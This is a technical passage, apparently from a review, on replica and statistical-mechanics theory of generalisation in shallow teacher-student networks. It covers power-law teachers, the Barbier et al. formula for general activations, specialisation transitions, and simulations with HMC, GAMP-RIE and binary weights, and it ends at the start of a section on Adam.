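So far the teacher's hidden units have had similar strength. If a few directions in the teacher's matrix matter much more than the rest, a narrow student may do better than a wide one, because it can fit only the strongest ones. Girardin and colleagues studied this case with a teacher in which the $i$-th largest eigenvalue of $M^*$ falls as $i^{-\beta}$, with $\beta>1/2$. For $\beta=1.25$, the first direction carries about 75% of the variance of the teacher's output, the second 13% and the third 5%.

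Their formula is the one above with only the $k$ largest eigenvalues kept, but they apply it at finite $d$ and for any relation between $n$, $k$ and $d$. When there are many more samples than input dimensions but far fewer than $d^2$, and the penalty is weak, the error goes through several stages as the width grows.

At small width, the student learns the $k$ strongest directions and misses the others. The error is then roughly the variance that it misses,

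$$\sum_{i>k}i^{-2\beta}\approx\frac{k^{1-2\beta}}{2\beta-1}.$$

For $\beta=1.25$ it falls as $k^{-1.5}$, so doubling the width reduces it by a factor of 2.8. Once the next direction of the teacher is too weak to stand out from the noise, extra units fit label noise, and the error rises in proportion to $kd/n$, the number of weights per sample. The error peaks when $k$ is of order $n/d$, where the student can just fit the whole training set. It then falls again, because the fitted noise is spread over more directions, and eventually stops depending on the width.

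The best width follows from setting the first two effects equal. If $k^{1-2\beta}$ matches $kd/n$, then

$$k\sim\left(\frac nd\right)^{1/(2\beta)},\qquad \text{error}\sim\left(\frac nd\right)^{-\left(1-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)}.$$

For $\beta=1.25$ the best width grows as $n^{0.4}$ and the error at that width falls as $n^{-0.6}$, so doubling the number of samples multiplies the error by about 0.66. With $d=400$ and $n=40{,}000$, the best width is about 6 units and the peak is at about 100, up to constant factors. Girardin and colleagues trained networks with $d=400$ and $\beta=1.25$ and observed both power laws. The measured errors also matched the full formula, even for a student with a single hidden unit.

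This exponent is the best that any method can achieve. *Scaling Laws and Spectra of Shallow Neural Networks* (Defilippis, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had derived the Bayes-optimal rate for such teachers in an analysis of full-width students. A full-width student with a weak penalty also achieves this rate at first. Once $n$ exceeds a power of $d$ ($d^{1.4}$ for $\beta=1.25$, or about 4,400 samples at $d=400$), the student starts to overfit and its error rises until $n$ is of order $d^2$. The right penalty removes this rise and restores the optimal rate.

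Training at the best width can therefore replace tuning the penalty. Girardin and colleagues found a third option, pruning, which trains a full-width network with a weak penalty and then keeps only the largest eigenvalues of its matrix. Pruning needs a single training run on a convex problem, whereas finding the best width or penalty usually takes several runs. The errors of all three methods have the same exponent but may differ by constant factors. No penalty can compensate for a student whose width is smaller than the number of directions worth learning.

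This explains why a model can get worse as it grows even though a well-chosen width would have avoided the problem. The result is for a favourable case, in which the teacher has a clear ranking of directions, the inputs are Gaussian, and a quadratic network can learn a direction without matching a particular hidden unit. Girardin and colleagues do not expect the exponents to carry over to deep networks.

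### Where the proofs stop

The theorem of Erba and colleagues requires $k\ge d$, a fixed ratio $n/d^2$ and a teacher whose eigenvalue density has a limit. A power-law teacher in the range $n\ll d^2$ does not meet these conditions, so Defilippis and colleagues used the same equations heuristically and checked them against simulations. Girardin and colleagues depart further from the theorem, because limiting the rank makes the problem non-convex and the method of proof no longer applies. They present their formula as a replica prediction and its proof as an open problem. The scaling laws, including the exponents $-1.5$ and $-0.6$, follow from that formula after a further approximation of the eigenvalue density.

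When $n$ is proportional to $d^2$, the formula agrees with the one Martin and colleagues derived from the training dynamics, which gives it some independent support. Both derivations have the same difficulty when the width limit cuts through the mass of eigenvalues that come from noise. A condition required for replica symmetry then holds only if $n$ is much larger than $d^2\ln d$, and Martin and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of their final state to small disturbances grows as $\ln d$ in the corresponding case. They suspect that the full dynamics removes the instability, because the simulations show no trace of it. But $\ln d$ is 4.6 at $d=100$ and 6.0 at $d=400$, so simulations of this size could easily miss a failure that grows so slowly.

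## One hidden layer with a general activation: how the error is calculated

Physicists could solve the quadratic network because its output depends on the weights only through one matrix, whose distribution is unchanged by rotation. Almost any other activation breaks this symmetry, so a theory of ReLU networks has to handle both the matrix and the alignment of individual student units with the teacher's.

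Jean Barbier, Francesco Camilli, Minh-Toan Nguyen, Mauro Pastore and Rudy Skerk worked out such a theory in three papers in 2025. In January, *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* gave two formulas, one for a student whose units have aligned and one for a student whose units have not. In May, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* replaced them with a single formula. The October paper, *Statistical physics of deep learning*, keeps that formula for one hidden layer and gives the fullest derivation.

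The teacher's inner weights are independent, with mean zero and variance one. They can be Gaussian, or $+1$ or $-1$ at random. The readouts have mean $\bar v$ and mean square one. The activation can be any function with a Hermite expansion. Its constant part $\mu_0$ only shifts every output by a known amount, so we can set it to zero.

The calculation assumes the student knows the teacher's readouts. This does not change the optimal error in the limit, because there are only $k$ readouts against $kd$ inner weights. If the readouts take a few fixed values, together they carry information of order $k$, or order $1/d$ per sample. The argument applies only to the optimal error. In ordinary training, it can matter whether the readouts are fixed or learned.

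### Copies with Gaussian outputs

The replica method needs the average of $Z^s$, where $Z$ is the posterior's normalising constant and $s$ the number of copies of the student. The teacher counts as copy number 0. Once all the weights are fixed, the $n$ samples are independent, so

$$\mathbb{E}Z^s=\int\prod_{a=0}^{s}dP(W^a)\left[\mathbb{E}_x\int dy\prod_{a=0}^{s}P(y\mid\lambda^a)\right]^n.$$

Here $W^a$ contains the inner weights of copy $a$, $\lambda^a$ is its output on a random input $x$, and $P(y\mid\lambda)$ is the Gaussian density of a label $y$ with mean $\lambda$ and variance $\Delta$. The bracket depends on the weights only through the joint distribution of the $s+1$ outputs.

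Barbier and colleagues assume that this joint distribution is Gaussian whenever the copies are typical samples from the posterior. This is plausible because each output is a sum over many hidden units. But the units of a trained student all depend on the same data, so the central limit theorem does not directly apply, and nobody has proved the assumption at this sample size. The assumption extends the Gaussian equivalence that holds when $n$ is proportional to $d$. Cui and colleagues had suspected that non-Gaussian corrections would make that approach fail once $n$ reaches the order of $d^2$. In the new theory the outputs remain Gaussian, but their covariance now includes nonlinear terms.

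Barbier and colleagues also tested the hypothesis directly. They took a teacher with 300 inputs, 150 hidden units and a ReLU activation shifted to have mean zero, generated 270,000 training samples ($\alpha=3$, $\Delta=0.1$), and drew students from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On new inputs, the teacher's output followed the predicted Gaussian density, which is not surprising for a random network. The part of the student's output uncorrelated with the teacher's was also Gaussian, with the predicted variance, which is stronger evidence for the hypothesis.

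Barbier and colleagues also tested the two outputs jointly, comparing the measured average of $\exp(t_0\lambda^0+t_1\lambda^1)$ with its Gaussian value at 441 pairs of $t_0$ and $t_1$ between 0 and 1. The average relative error was 1.5%. This supports the assumption for the bulk of the distribution, in one setting and for one student at a time, but the derivation uses it for any number of copies.

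With squared error, the covariance of the outputs determines the optimal test error exactly, even if the outputs are not Gaussian. The Gaussian hypothesis is needed to find the covariance that the posterior produces.

### The covariance, order by order

By the Nishimori identity, all copies (the teacher included) have the same output variance, which we can call $K_{\mathrm d}$, and every pair has the same covariance $K$. The optimal error above the label noise is then simply $K_{\mathrm d}-K$. For two copies $a$ and $b$, the same Hermite expansion as for scarce data gives

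$$K=\sum_{\ell\ge1}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}R_\ell,\qquad R_\ell=\frac1k\sum_{i,j=1}^{k}v_iv_j\,\Omega_{ij}^{\,\ell},\qquad \Omega_{ij}=\frac{w_i^a\cdot w_j^b}{d}.$$

The table $\Omega$ of overlaps between the units of the two copies has $k^2$ entries, and this size is the difficulty that stopped the theory of narrow networks. But the covariance depends on $\Omega$ only through the numbers $R_\ell$, most of which simplify.

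The first, $R_1$, compares the linear parts of the two networks. The data determine these perfectly at this sample size, so $R_1=1$, which contributes $\mu_1^2$ to the covariance.

Barbier and colleagues assume that each student unit can align with at most one teacher unit. After renumbering the units, the large overlaps are on the diagonal of $\Omega$, and all others are of order $1/\sqrt d$. For $\ell\ge3$, the contribution of these small overlaps to $R_\ell$ vanishes as $d$ grows, so only the diagonal matters. In the example network with $d=200$, $k=100$, all readouts equal to one, and two unrelated copies, the off-diagonal entries contribute about 0.5 to $R_2$, a random amount of about 0.001 to $R_3$, and about 0.007 to $R_4$. As $d$ grows, the contribution to $R_2$ tends to $\gamma$ and the other two vanish.

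The diagonal also has a short description. Units with the same readout value $v$ are interchangeable, so they should all have the same overlap with their partners:

$$Q(v)=\text{average of }\Omega_{ii}\text{ over the units with readout }v.$$

This function, the overlap profile, gives $R_\ell=\mathbb{E}_v[v^2Q(v)^\ell]$ for every $\ell\ge3$, so it replaces infinitely many order parameters. With equal readouts, it is a single number $Q$. For continuous readouts, one sorts the values into bins, lets $d$ go to infinity, and only then narrows the bins, so each bin always contains a very large number of units.

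The quadratic order has to keep its own order parameter, because there the small overlaps add up. In terms of the matrix from the analysis of training, now with readouts,

$$M=\frac{1}{\sqrt{kd}}\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\,w_iw_i^{\top},\qquad R_2=\frac1d\,\mathrm{Tr}(M^aM^b).$$

In the example network, a student that has learned nothing has $R_2=0.5$, and one that has learned the teacher's matrix perfectly has $R_2=1.5$. The second student may still have no aligned units. Its overlaps with the teacher's units would then have a typical size of about 0.12, compared with 0.07 for the first student, and would be spread over the whole table. A theory that tracks only the diagonal would not capture anything the second student has learned.

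The covariance and the variance are now

$$K=\mu_1^2+\frac{\mu_2^2}{2}R_2+\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[v^2g(Q(v))\right],\qquad K_{\mathrm d}=\mu_1^2+\frac{\mu_2^2}{2}(1+\gamma\bar v^2)+g(1),$$

$$g(x)=\sum_{\ell\ge3}\frac{\mu_\ell^2}{\ell!}x^\ell .$$

To check these simplifications, Barbier and colleagues started Hamiltonian Monte Carlo at the teacher's weights, for a ReLU network with $d=200$, $k=100$ and $\Delta=0.1$, and tracked the first five overlaps $R_\ell$. The linear overlap $R_1$ stayed close to 1. With 40,000 samples and equal readouts, the overlaps of order three and above decayed to zero, while $R_2$ settled at its predicted value. With 120,000 samples and Gaussian readouts, those of order three and above stayed positive, at their predicted values.

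### Counting the weights behind each value

The exponent in the replica calculation has two parts. The first measures how well networks with given $Q$ and $R_2$ fit the labels. It depends only on the covariance, and the Gaussian hypothesis makes it easy to evaluate. The second measures how many sets of weights have those values of $Q$ and $R_2$, and is hard to evaluate.

Fixing $Q$ alone is a standard calculation. The condition is quadratic in the weights, so the calculation separates into independent problems for single weights. Fixing $R_2$ as well adds a condition of fourth order, which couples weights across all units and inputs. Barbier and colleagues therefore rewrote this condition in terms of the matrices $M^0,\dots,M^s$, which makes it quadratic, but the calculation then requires the distribution of these matrices when the copies have overlap profile $Q$.

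That distribution is complicated because the matrices come from weights that need not be Gaussian, and the shared alignment makes the copies depend on each other. Most importantly, if the weights are $\pm1$, the distribution is not rotationally invariant, so the HCIZ integral (the average over rotations used to solve the quadratic case) cannot be applied directly.

The new step is to replace this distribution with a tractable one:

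$$\tilde P(M^0,\dots,M^s)\;\propto\;\prod_{a=0}^{s}P_G(M^a)\prod_{a<b}\exp\!\left(\frac{d\,\tau}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(M^aM^b)\right).$$

Here $P_G$ is the distribution that $M$ would have if its inner weights were Gaussian, with the same readouts. It is rotationally invariant and it keeps the dependence between the entries of $M$, including the triangles that defeated the cavity method. The exponential factors make the copies resemble each other, and the number $\tau$ sets how strongly. Barbier and colleagues choose $\tau$ so that the average of $\frac1d\mathrm{Tr}(M^aM^b)$ is the same as under the true distribution, where they calculate it to be

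$$\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[v^2Q(v)^2\right]+\gamma\bar v^2 .$$

For equal readouts, this is $Q^2+\gamma$. In the example network, an overlap of $Q=0.8$ therefore implies an average $R_2$ of 1.14, even if the data provide no further information about the matrix.

Two arguments support the replacement. First, for large matrices, the distribution of the weights should matter only through $Q$, as is common in random matrix theory. Second, among all joint distributions with the right average, $\tilde P$ is the closest to that of independent matrices drawn from $P_G$. These arguments make the choice reasonable, but matching one average does not guarantee that the two distributions give the same answer, which makes the replacement the weakest step in the derivation.

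The coupling between the copies has a useful interpretation. Suppose someone observed the teacher's matrix through noise, as $Y=\sqrt{\tau}\,M+G$, where $G$ is the Gaussian noise matrix of the quadratic case, and then drew the copies from the posterior given $Y$. They would be coupled in exactly the way that $\tilde P$ prescribes. The alignment of the units thus acts as a noisy glimpse of the matrix, and the problem becomes matrix denoising again. Let $D(x)$ be the lowest possible average error of an estimate of $M$, $\frac1d\sum_{ab}(M_{ab}-\hat M_{ab})^2$, from an observation of strength $x$. With no observation $D(0)=1$, and the condition that fixes $\tau$ is

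$$D(\tau)=1-\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[v^2Q(v)^2\right].$$

For the example network, the solution of the quadratic case gives $D(2)\approx0.25$, so an overlap of $Q\approx0.87$ is worth an observation of strength $\tau=2$.

The HCIZ integral now applies because it acts on matrices that come from the Gaussian reference distribution. The actual weight distribution enters in the single-weight problems that accompany $Q$, so one formula can cover both Gaussian and $\pm1$ weights.

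### The free entropy

After replica symmetry and the limit $s\to0$, the free entropy is the value at a stationary point of

$$f=\phi(K)+\frac{\gamma}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_v\!\left[\psi(\hat Q(v))-\tfrac12Q(v)\hat Q(v)\right]+\frac{(1+\gamma\bar v^2-R_2)\hat R_2}{4\alpha}+\frac{\iota(\tau)-\iota(\tau+\hat R_2)}{\alpha}.$$

The variables are $Q$, $R_2$ and a partner for each, $\hat Q$ and $\hat R_2$. The partners are signal strengths. $\hat Q(v)$ measures how clearly the student sees a single weight of a unit with readout $v$, and $\hat R_2$ how clearly the data show it the quadratic matrix. The functions have these meanings:

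- $\phi(K)=-\frac12\ln[2\pi e(\Delta+K_{\mathrm d}-K)]$ is the average log-probability that the student assigns to a new label. It rises as the test error falls.
- $\psi(x)$ is the free entropy of estimating one weight $w$ from the noisy number $\sqrt x\,w+\xi$, with $\xi$ standard Gaussian. This is where the distribution of the inner weights matters. For Gaussian weights, $\psi(x)=\frac12[x-\ln(1+x)]$.
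- $\iota(x)=\frac14\int_0^xD(u)\,du$ is the information, divided by $d^2$, that an observation of strength $x$ carries about $M$. The difference of the two terms accounts for the step from what the aligned units reveal, $\tau$, to what the student knows in total, $\tau+\hat R_2$.

For equal readouts and Gaussian weights, setting the derivatives to zero gives four equations. With $E=\Delta+K_{\mathrm d}-K$ for the test error including label noise, they are

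$$\hat R_2=\frac{\alpha\mu_2^2}{E},\qquad R_2=1+\gamma-D(\tau+\hat R_2),$$

$$\hat Q=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\frac{g'(Q)}{E}+\frac{R_2-\gamma-Q^2}{2\gamma}\,\frac{d\tau}{dQ},\qquad Q=\frac{\hat Q}{1+\hat Q}.$$

For $\pm1$ weights, only the last equation changes, to $Q=\mathbb{E}\tanh(\hat Q+\sqrt{\hat Q}\,\xi)$.

The signal about the individual weights, $\hat Q$, has two terms. The first comes from the cubic and higher parts of the labels. The second is positive when the student's estimate of the quadratic matrix is more accurate than its aligned units alone would make it. Both terms vanish at $Q=0$, so a student with no aligned units is always a solution. For this solution, the other two equations are those of a quadratic network with label noise $\Delta+g(1)$ instead of $\Delta$, because the higher parts of the teacher act as noise.

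Iterating the equations from $Q=0$ gives the unaligned solution, and iterating from $Q$ near 1 gives an aligned solution if one exists. If there are several solutions, the one with the largest $f$ describes the optimal student.

If the activation has no quadratic part, as with tanh, the covariance no longer depends on $R_2$, so $\hat R_2=0$ and the last two terms of the formula disappear. The remaining terms involve only single weights and single labels, much like the theory of narrow networks. This explains why Pérez Ortiz and colleagues found that the narrow and extensive-width results coincide for such activations. With a quadratic part, the formula contains a matrix problem that does not separate into problems about single weights.

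### A worked example

A simple activation that has both a quadratic and a cubic part is

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{\mathrm{He}_2(x)}{\sqrt2}+\frac{\mathrm{He}_3(x)}{6}.$$

Its Hermite coefficients are $\mu_2=\sqrt2$ and $\mu_3=1$, and all the others are zero. The quadratic part therefore enters the covariance with weight $\mu_2^2/2=1$ and the cubic part with weight $\mu_3^2/6=1/6$, so $g(x)=x^3/6$. Take all readouts equal to one and $\gamma=0.5$. Then

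$$K_{\mathrm d}=1.5+\tfrac16,\qquad K=R_2+\frac{Q^3}{6},$$

and the error above the label noise is

$$K_{\mathrm d}-K=(1.5-R_2)+\frac{1-Q^3}{6}.$$

The first bracket is what the student has not learned of the quadratic matrix, and the second term is what it has not learned of the cubic part. The table gives a few cases.

| Student | $R_2$ | $Q$ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No data | 0.5 | 0 | 1.167 |
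| Quadratic matrix half learned | 1.0 | 0 | 0.667 |
| Quadratic matrix fully learned, no units aligned | 1.5 | 0 | 0.167 |
| All units aligned | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

The student starts at $R_2=0.5$ instead of zero because its prior gives the average of $M$, which is a multiple of the identity matrix. Without any data, the student can use this average to predict how the teacher's output varies with the length of the input.

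As long as $Q=0$, the error cannot fall below $1/6$, however much data the student has. The cubic part of the error depends on $Q^3$, so alignment has to be fairly strong to reduce it much. An overlap of 0.5 removes only an eighth of the cubic error, and an overlap of 0.8 removes about half. The quadratic part depends on $Q^2$, so it falls sooner as the overlap grows.

The equations also show how the error depends on the number of samples while $Q=0$. Barbier and colleagues simulated this activation with $d=150$, $k=75$ and a lot of label noise, $\Delta=1.25$. Suppose the data provide an observation of strength $\hat R_2=2$. Then $D(2)\approx0.25$, which gives $R_2\approx1.25$ and an error of $0.25+0.167\approx0.417$, or $E\approx1.667$ with the label noise. Since $\hat R_2=\alpha\mu_2^2/E$, this requires $\alpha=E\approx1.667$, or 37,500 samples for 11,250 inner weights. The cubic part,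 0.167, is about two fifths of the remaining error.

### Is the formula exact?

Barbier and colleagues assess the formula differently depending on the quadratic coefficient $\mu_2$. For activations with $\mu_2=0$, they conjecture that the formula is exact and give a partial proof for a special case. The matrix problem is then absent, so the replacement of the matrix distribution plays no role. Three parts of the argument still need proof: the Gaussian hypothesis, the claim that only the diagonal overlaps matter from the cubic order upwards, and the concentration of the order parameters around fixed values, which is a familiar property of Bayes-optimal problems.

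When $\mu_2\neq0$, they say they can neither confirm nor rule out that the formula is exact, and Barbier and colleagues had called it a "tractable approximation" in May. It passes several checks. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, its error agrees with the value that Cui and colleagues found in the limit of large $n/d$. With $\pm1$ inner weights and unlimited data, the student's information gain tends to $\ln2$ per weight, the maximum for a weight with two possible values. The formula for Gaussian weights would eventually exceed this limit, so the weights' distribution has to matter at some point.

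The formula is also better than the one it replaced. For an aligned student, Barbier and colleagues had treated the entries of the quadratic matrix as independent Gaussian variables, a simplification adapted from earlier work on matrix factorisation. This turns the last term of the free entropy into a simple logarithm,

$$-\frac{1}{4\alpha}\ln\!\left[1+\hat R_2(1-Q^2)\right],$$

but it discards the dependence between entries. It also fails badly for small $\alpha$, where the student has not aligned. They therefore computed a second free entropy for the unaligned student and took the larger of the two. In the later comparison for ReLU, with $d=200$ and $\gamma=0.5$, the two-formula version placed the start of alignment at a larger $\alpha$ than the simulations showed, and its overlaps fitted much worse. For activations with $\mu_2=0$, the two versions are identical.

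The most serious test is the purely quadratic activation with Gaussian weights, where Xu and colleagues have proved the answer. The true solution has $Q=0$ for every $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, because rotating the hidden units leaves the function unchanged. Setting $Q=0$ in the general formula reproduces their theorem. But when Barbier and colleagues maximised the formula numerically, they found the maximum at $Q>0$ for $\gamma$ below about 1, and correctly at $Q=0$ for larger $\gamma$. The free entropy at the false maximum differs from the true value by at most about 1%, since $f$ hardly changes with $Q$. They suggest that numerical error may be the cause, because $\iota$ is hard to evaluate, especially for small $\gamma$.

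A short calculation points to the formula itself. For small $Q$, the condition on $\tau$ gives $\tau\approx Q^2$. Expanding $f$ around the unaligned solution, for equal readouts, then gives a change of

$$\frac{R_2-2\gamma}{4\alpha}\,Q^2 .$$

If this change is positive, $Q=0$ cannot be the maximum. Since $R_2$ is never larger than $1+\gamma$, the change is never positive for $\gamma\ge1$. For $\gamma<1$, it becomes positive once $R_2$ exceeds $2\gamma$. In the example network, this happens when the student has learned half of the quadratic matrix, which takes between 5,000 and 10,000 noiseless samples. The boundary at $\gamma=1$ agrees with the one Barbier and colleagues found numerically, so better numerics would probably not remove the disagreement.

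The same expansion holds for any activation with a quadratic part, because the cubic and higher parts affect $f$ only at order $Q^3$ and above. For networks narrower than their input, the formula may therefore predict some alignment too early. The 1% figure is less reassuring about the overlap than about the free entropy, because a small error in the value of a nearly flat function can move its maximum a long way.

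Barbier and colleagues see a possible way to improve the approximation when the readouts differ. Units that share a readout value together contribute one piece of $M$, and different pieces need not follow the same distribution. Tracking the pieces separately would match more averages of the true distribution. But it would also couple the copies of different pieces to each other, which breaks rotational invariance again and leads to matrix integrals that nobody knows how to solve.

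## One hidden layer with a general activation: predictions and experiments

The formula for a general activation has two kinds of solution, and which has the larger free entropy depends on the amount of data. With little data, the best student learns the teacher's linear part and some of its quadratic matrix, but none of the student's units resembles any particular teacher unit. Barbier and colleagues call this the universal phase. In the specialisation phase, which begins above a critical sample ratio $\alpha_{\mathrm{sp}}$, individual student units align with individual teacher units.

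### Learning without alignment

A student in the universal phase learns the best quadratic approximation of the teacher that the data allow. Its error above the label noise is

$$\frac{\mu_2^2}{2}\left(1+\gamma\bar v^2-R_2\right)+g(1).$$

The bracket is the part of the quadratic matrix that the student has not learned yet, and it shrinks as $\alpha$ grows. The constant $g(1)$ is the total weight of the cubic and higher parts, and more data do not reduce it.

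The phase is universal because the teacher's inner weights matter only through the eigenvalues of the matrix $M$. In the limit, the eigenvalue density is the same for Gaussian weights as for random $\pm 1$ weights. Information about which kind of weights the teacher has therefore doesn't help a student that has access only to $M$.

The error behaves very differently for ReLU and tanh. The table shows the error for $\gamma=0.5$, $\Delta=0.1$ and equal readouts, assuming that no units align.

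| Activation | $\alpha$ close to 0 | $\alpha=1$ | very large $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.091 | about 0.04 | 0.011 |
| tanh(2x) | 0.103 | 0.103 | 0.103 |

A ReLU student starts to improve immediately because it learns the quadratic matrix gradually as the number of samples grows. It can remove almost nine tenths of its remaining error without aligning any of its units. Tanh has no quadratic part, so once a tanh student has learned the linear part, which takes a vanishing share of the data, only the cubic and higher parts remain. It can learn those only by aligning its units, so its error stays flat until the transition and then drops.

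For an activation with no quadratic part, equal readouts and Gaussian weights, we can work out where the drop occurs. The free entropy reduces to a function of the overlap $Q$ alone,

$$f(Q)=\text{constant}-\frac12\ln E(Q)+\frac{\gamma}{2\alpha}\left[Q+\ln(1-Q)\right],\qquad E(Q)=\Delta+g(1)-g(Q).$$

The logarithm of the test error $E$ favours alignment. The last term opposes it, because only a few sets of weights have a large overlap with the teacher's. More data make the last term smaller. The aligned student wins once $f(Q)$ exceeds $f(0)$ for some $Q$, which gives

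$$\alpha_{\mathrm{sp}}=\gamma\,\min_{Q}\frac{-Q-\ln(1-Q)}{\ln\left[E(0)/E(Q)\right]}.$$

For tanh(2x) with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.1$, this is about 1.76, or roughly 70,000 samples for 20,000 inner weights when $d=200$ and $k=100$. At this point the overlap jumps from zero to about 0.83 and the error falls from 0.103 to about 0.055.

The change has to be a jump because, for small $Q$, the last term lowers the free entropy by an amount proportional to $Q^2$, while the lower error raises it only by an amount proportional to $Q^3$. Slight alignment therefore always lowers the free entropy, and only strong alignment can raise it. A strongly aligned solution exists from $\alpha\approx1.62$, but it is metastable until 1.76 because the unaligned solution has the larger free entropy.

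### Strong units align first

A unit with a large readout affects the labels more, so the data contain more information about its weights. In the formula for an activation without a quadratic part, the equation for units with readout $v$ depends on the data only through $\alpha v^2/E$, where $E$ is the current test error. A small group of units with this readout aligns once $\alpha v^2$ exceeds a fixed multiple of $E$, about $9.6E$ for tanh(2x) and $\gamma=0.5$. The order in which a student learns the teacher's units therefore depends on how the readouts are distributed.

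If all readouts are equal, the units align together, apart from at most a vanishing fraction, and there is a single transition.

Barbier and colleagues also studied readouts that take the four values $\pm3/\sqrt5$ and $\pm1/\sqrt5$ equally often. The half of the hidden units with the larger readouts accounts for 90% of the output variance. For tanh with the same $\gamma$ and $\Delta$, these units align at $\alpha\approx1$, much earlier than the units of a network with equal readouts, and the error falls from 0.103 to about 0.06. The other half does not align until $\alpha$ is slightly above 5, and this second transition lowers the error by only about 0.003. The overlap $R_2$ of the quadratic matrices also jumps at the first transition. A tanh teacher's labels have no quadratic part, so the student can learn the matrix only from its aligned units.

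Gaussian readouts take a continuous range of values, so in the limit there is an infinite sequence of transitions. The units with the largest readouts align first, and as $\alpha$ grows the boundary between aligned and unaligned units moves down towards zero. The error falls smoothly because each newly aligned group is vanishingly small. For tanh at $\alpha=5$, the boundary is at a readout of about 0.46 in absolute value. Roughly a third of the units are still unaligned, but together they contribute only about 2% of the output's variance.

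Unequal readouts also narrow the range of $\alpha$ in which an aligned and an unaligned solution compete, which suggests that they make learning easier in practice as well as in principle.

### Simulations that start at the teacher

To test these predictions, Barbier and colleagues sampled students from the posterior with HMC for $d=200$, $k=100$, $\Delta=0.1$, both activations and all three kinds of readouts. They started each run at the teacher's weights and gave the student the teacher's readouts. To reduce random fluctuations, they assigned each of the four readout values to exactly a quarter of the units and replaced random Gaussian readouts with evenly spaced quantiles of the Gaussian distribution. They computed the error as half that of a single sample on 100,000 new inputs and averaged each point over 12 teachers, each with its own training set.

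The errors followed the aligned solution closely in every case, and so did the overlaps, which are a more demanding test. For tanh with four readout values, the overlaps of the strong and weak units followed separate predicted curves as $\alpha$ grew. For ReLU with Gaussian readouts, Barbier and colleagues sorted the units into bins by readout and averaged over 100 data sets. The overlap was close to the predicted profile and vanished for the smallest readouts, even though every unit had started perfectly aligned. The errors and overlaps still matched the theory when the student also had to learn the readouts.

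These runs don't locate the transition very precisely, because HMC that starts at the teacher can stay in the aligned state even where the unaligned solution has the larger free entropy, as it does for tanh between $\alpha=1.62$ and 1.76. The runs confirm that the aligned solution exists and has the predicted error, but the formula is needed to determine which solution is optimal. They also don't test whether a student could find the aligned solution without knowing the teacher.

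For the universal phase, Barbier and colleagues extended GAMP-RIE, the algorithm that Maillard and colleagues had designed for quadratic networks. The extended version

1. estimates the constant and linear parts of the teacher from the data and subtracts them from the labels;
2. treats the cubic and higher parts as extra label noise of variance $g(1)$;
3. passes the corrected labels to the original algorithm, which estimates the quadratic matrix;
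4. adds the three estimated parts together to predict a new label.

This algorithm cannot align units, since it never estimates individual weights. Its error followed the universal curve at every $\alpha$, including values far above the transition. Barbier and colleagues also showed that, for large $d$, the algorithm's equations have the same fixed points as those of the unaligned solution. A fast algorithm can therefore achieve the universal error at any $\alpha$, whether or not ordinary training does.

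The extended algorithm's performance also explains why the optimal network did much better than a random feature model with three times as many trainable weights. In the same experiment ($d=150$, Gaussian readouts), GAMP-RIE only matched the error of a well-tuned kernel method, which cannot align units either. The optimal network's remaining advantage is due to specialisation. In other settings a universal student can also beat kernel methods, as the quadratic network with $k<d$ does.

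### Binary weights

Barbier and colleagues tested the claim of universality on networks with inner weights of $\pm1$, whose distribution is very different from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance. HMC needs continuous weights, so they used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes small random changes and accepts or rejects each one based on how it changes the posterior probability. They set $d=150$ and $k=75$, with equal readouts, a high noise level of $\Delta=1.25$ and 16 teachers per setting, and again started the sampler near the teacher.

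Below the transition, the errors agreed with the theory for Gaussian weights, as they should. Above it they were lower and agreed with the formula for binary weights. The three activations they tried behaved as follows:

- The cubic activation $\mathrm{He}_3/\sqrt6$ gives the same pattern as tanh. It has no linear or quadratic part, so a student that has not aligned learns nothing at all and has an error of 1, the full variance of the teacher's output.
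- The mixed activation $\mathrm{He}_2/\sqrt2+\mathrm{He}_3/6$ behaves more like ReLU. Its error declines from the start and drops further when the units align.
- The quadratic activation $\mathrm{He}_2/\sqrt2$ also has a transition, although a quadratic network with Gaussian weights never specialises.

Rotations of the hidden units prevent the student from identifying individual Gaussian weights. In the last case, however, a rotation usually turns the weights of $\pm1$ into other values, which the prior rules out. Only permutations of the units and sign changes keep every weight at $\pm1$, so with enough data the student can recover individual weights from the quadratic matrix. GAMP-RIE uses only the eigenvalue density, so its error stays on the universal curve.

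### What HMC reaches from a random start

In practice, training can't start at the teacher's weights, so Barbier and colleagues ran HMC from random weights. They tested ReLU with four-valued readouts at $\alpha=3$ and tanh with equal readouts at $\alpha=2.5$, both with $\gamma=0.5$ and $\Delta=0.1$. They repeated the runs for several input dimensions, with ten data sets for each.

When $d$ was large, the error fell quickly to the universal value and stopped abruptly. Much later, it moved slowly towards the error of the aligned solution. The plateau grew longer as $d$ increased.

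The formula explains the plateau well for tanh. The unaligned solution is a local maximum of $f(Q)$ at every $\alpha$, because a slight alignment always loses more log-probability than it gains. A student that starts with no alignment must therefore pass through less probable weights to reach the aligned state. A rough argument suggests that the time a sampler needs to cross this barrier by chance grows exponentially with $d$. If a single unit aligns on its own, the loss and the gain in log-probability are both proportional to $d$, the number of weights in that unit, so the height of the barrier is also proportional to $d$.

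At moderate $d$ the barrier can be low enough to cross. In earlier experiments with $d=150$ and equal readouts, Barbier and colleagues found that HMC from a random start reached the aligned state for tanh but stayed at the universal error for ReLU.

The ReLU result is harder to reconcile with the formula, which may predict alignment too early when $k<d$. For $k=d/2$ and equal readouts, the formula has no barrier once the student has learned half of the quadratic matrix, so a sampler should then leave the unaligned state fairly quickly. For ReLU with almost no label noise ($\Delta=10^{-4}$), the student reaches this point at $\alpha=0.22$, where Barbier and colleagues predict the transition. But the simulations show a plateau at much larger $\alpha$, so the true transition for this network is probably a jump at some $\alpha$ above 0.22. The errors that the formula predicts deep inside each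 phase still agree with the simulations.

Binary weights are harder still. Metropolis–Hastings never found the aligned solution from a random start for networks with equal readouts. It could even get stuck above the universal error at values of $\alpha$ where GAMP-RIE easily reached it.

### Adam and the rule for averaging

Barbier and colleagues trained with Adam, the optimizer most practitioners use, starting from random weights and minimizing the plain training error. They found that adding a penalty on large weights made no essential difference.

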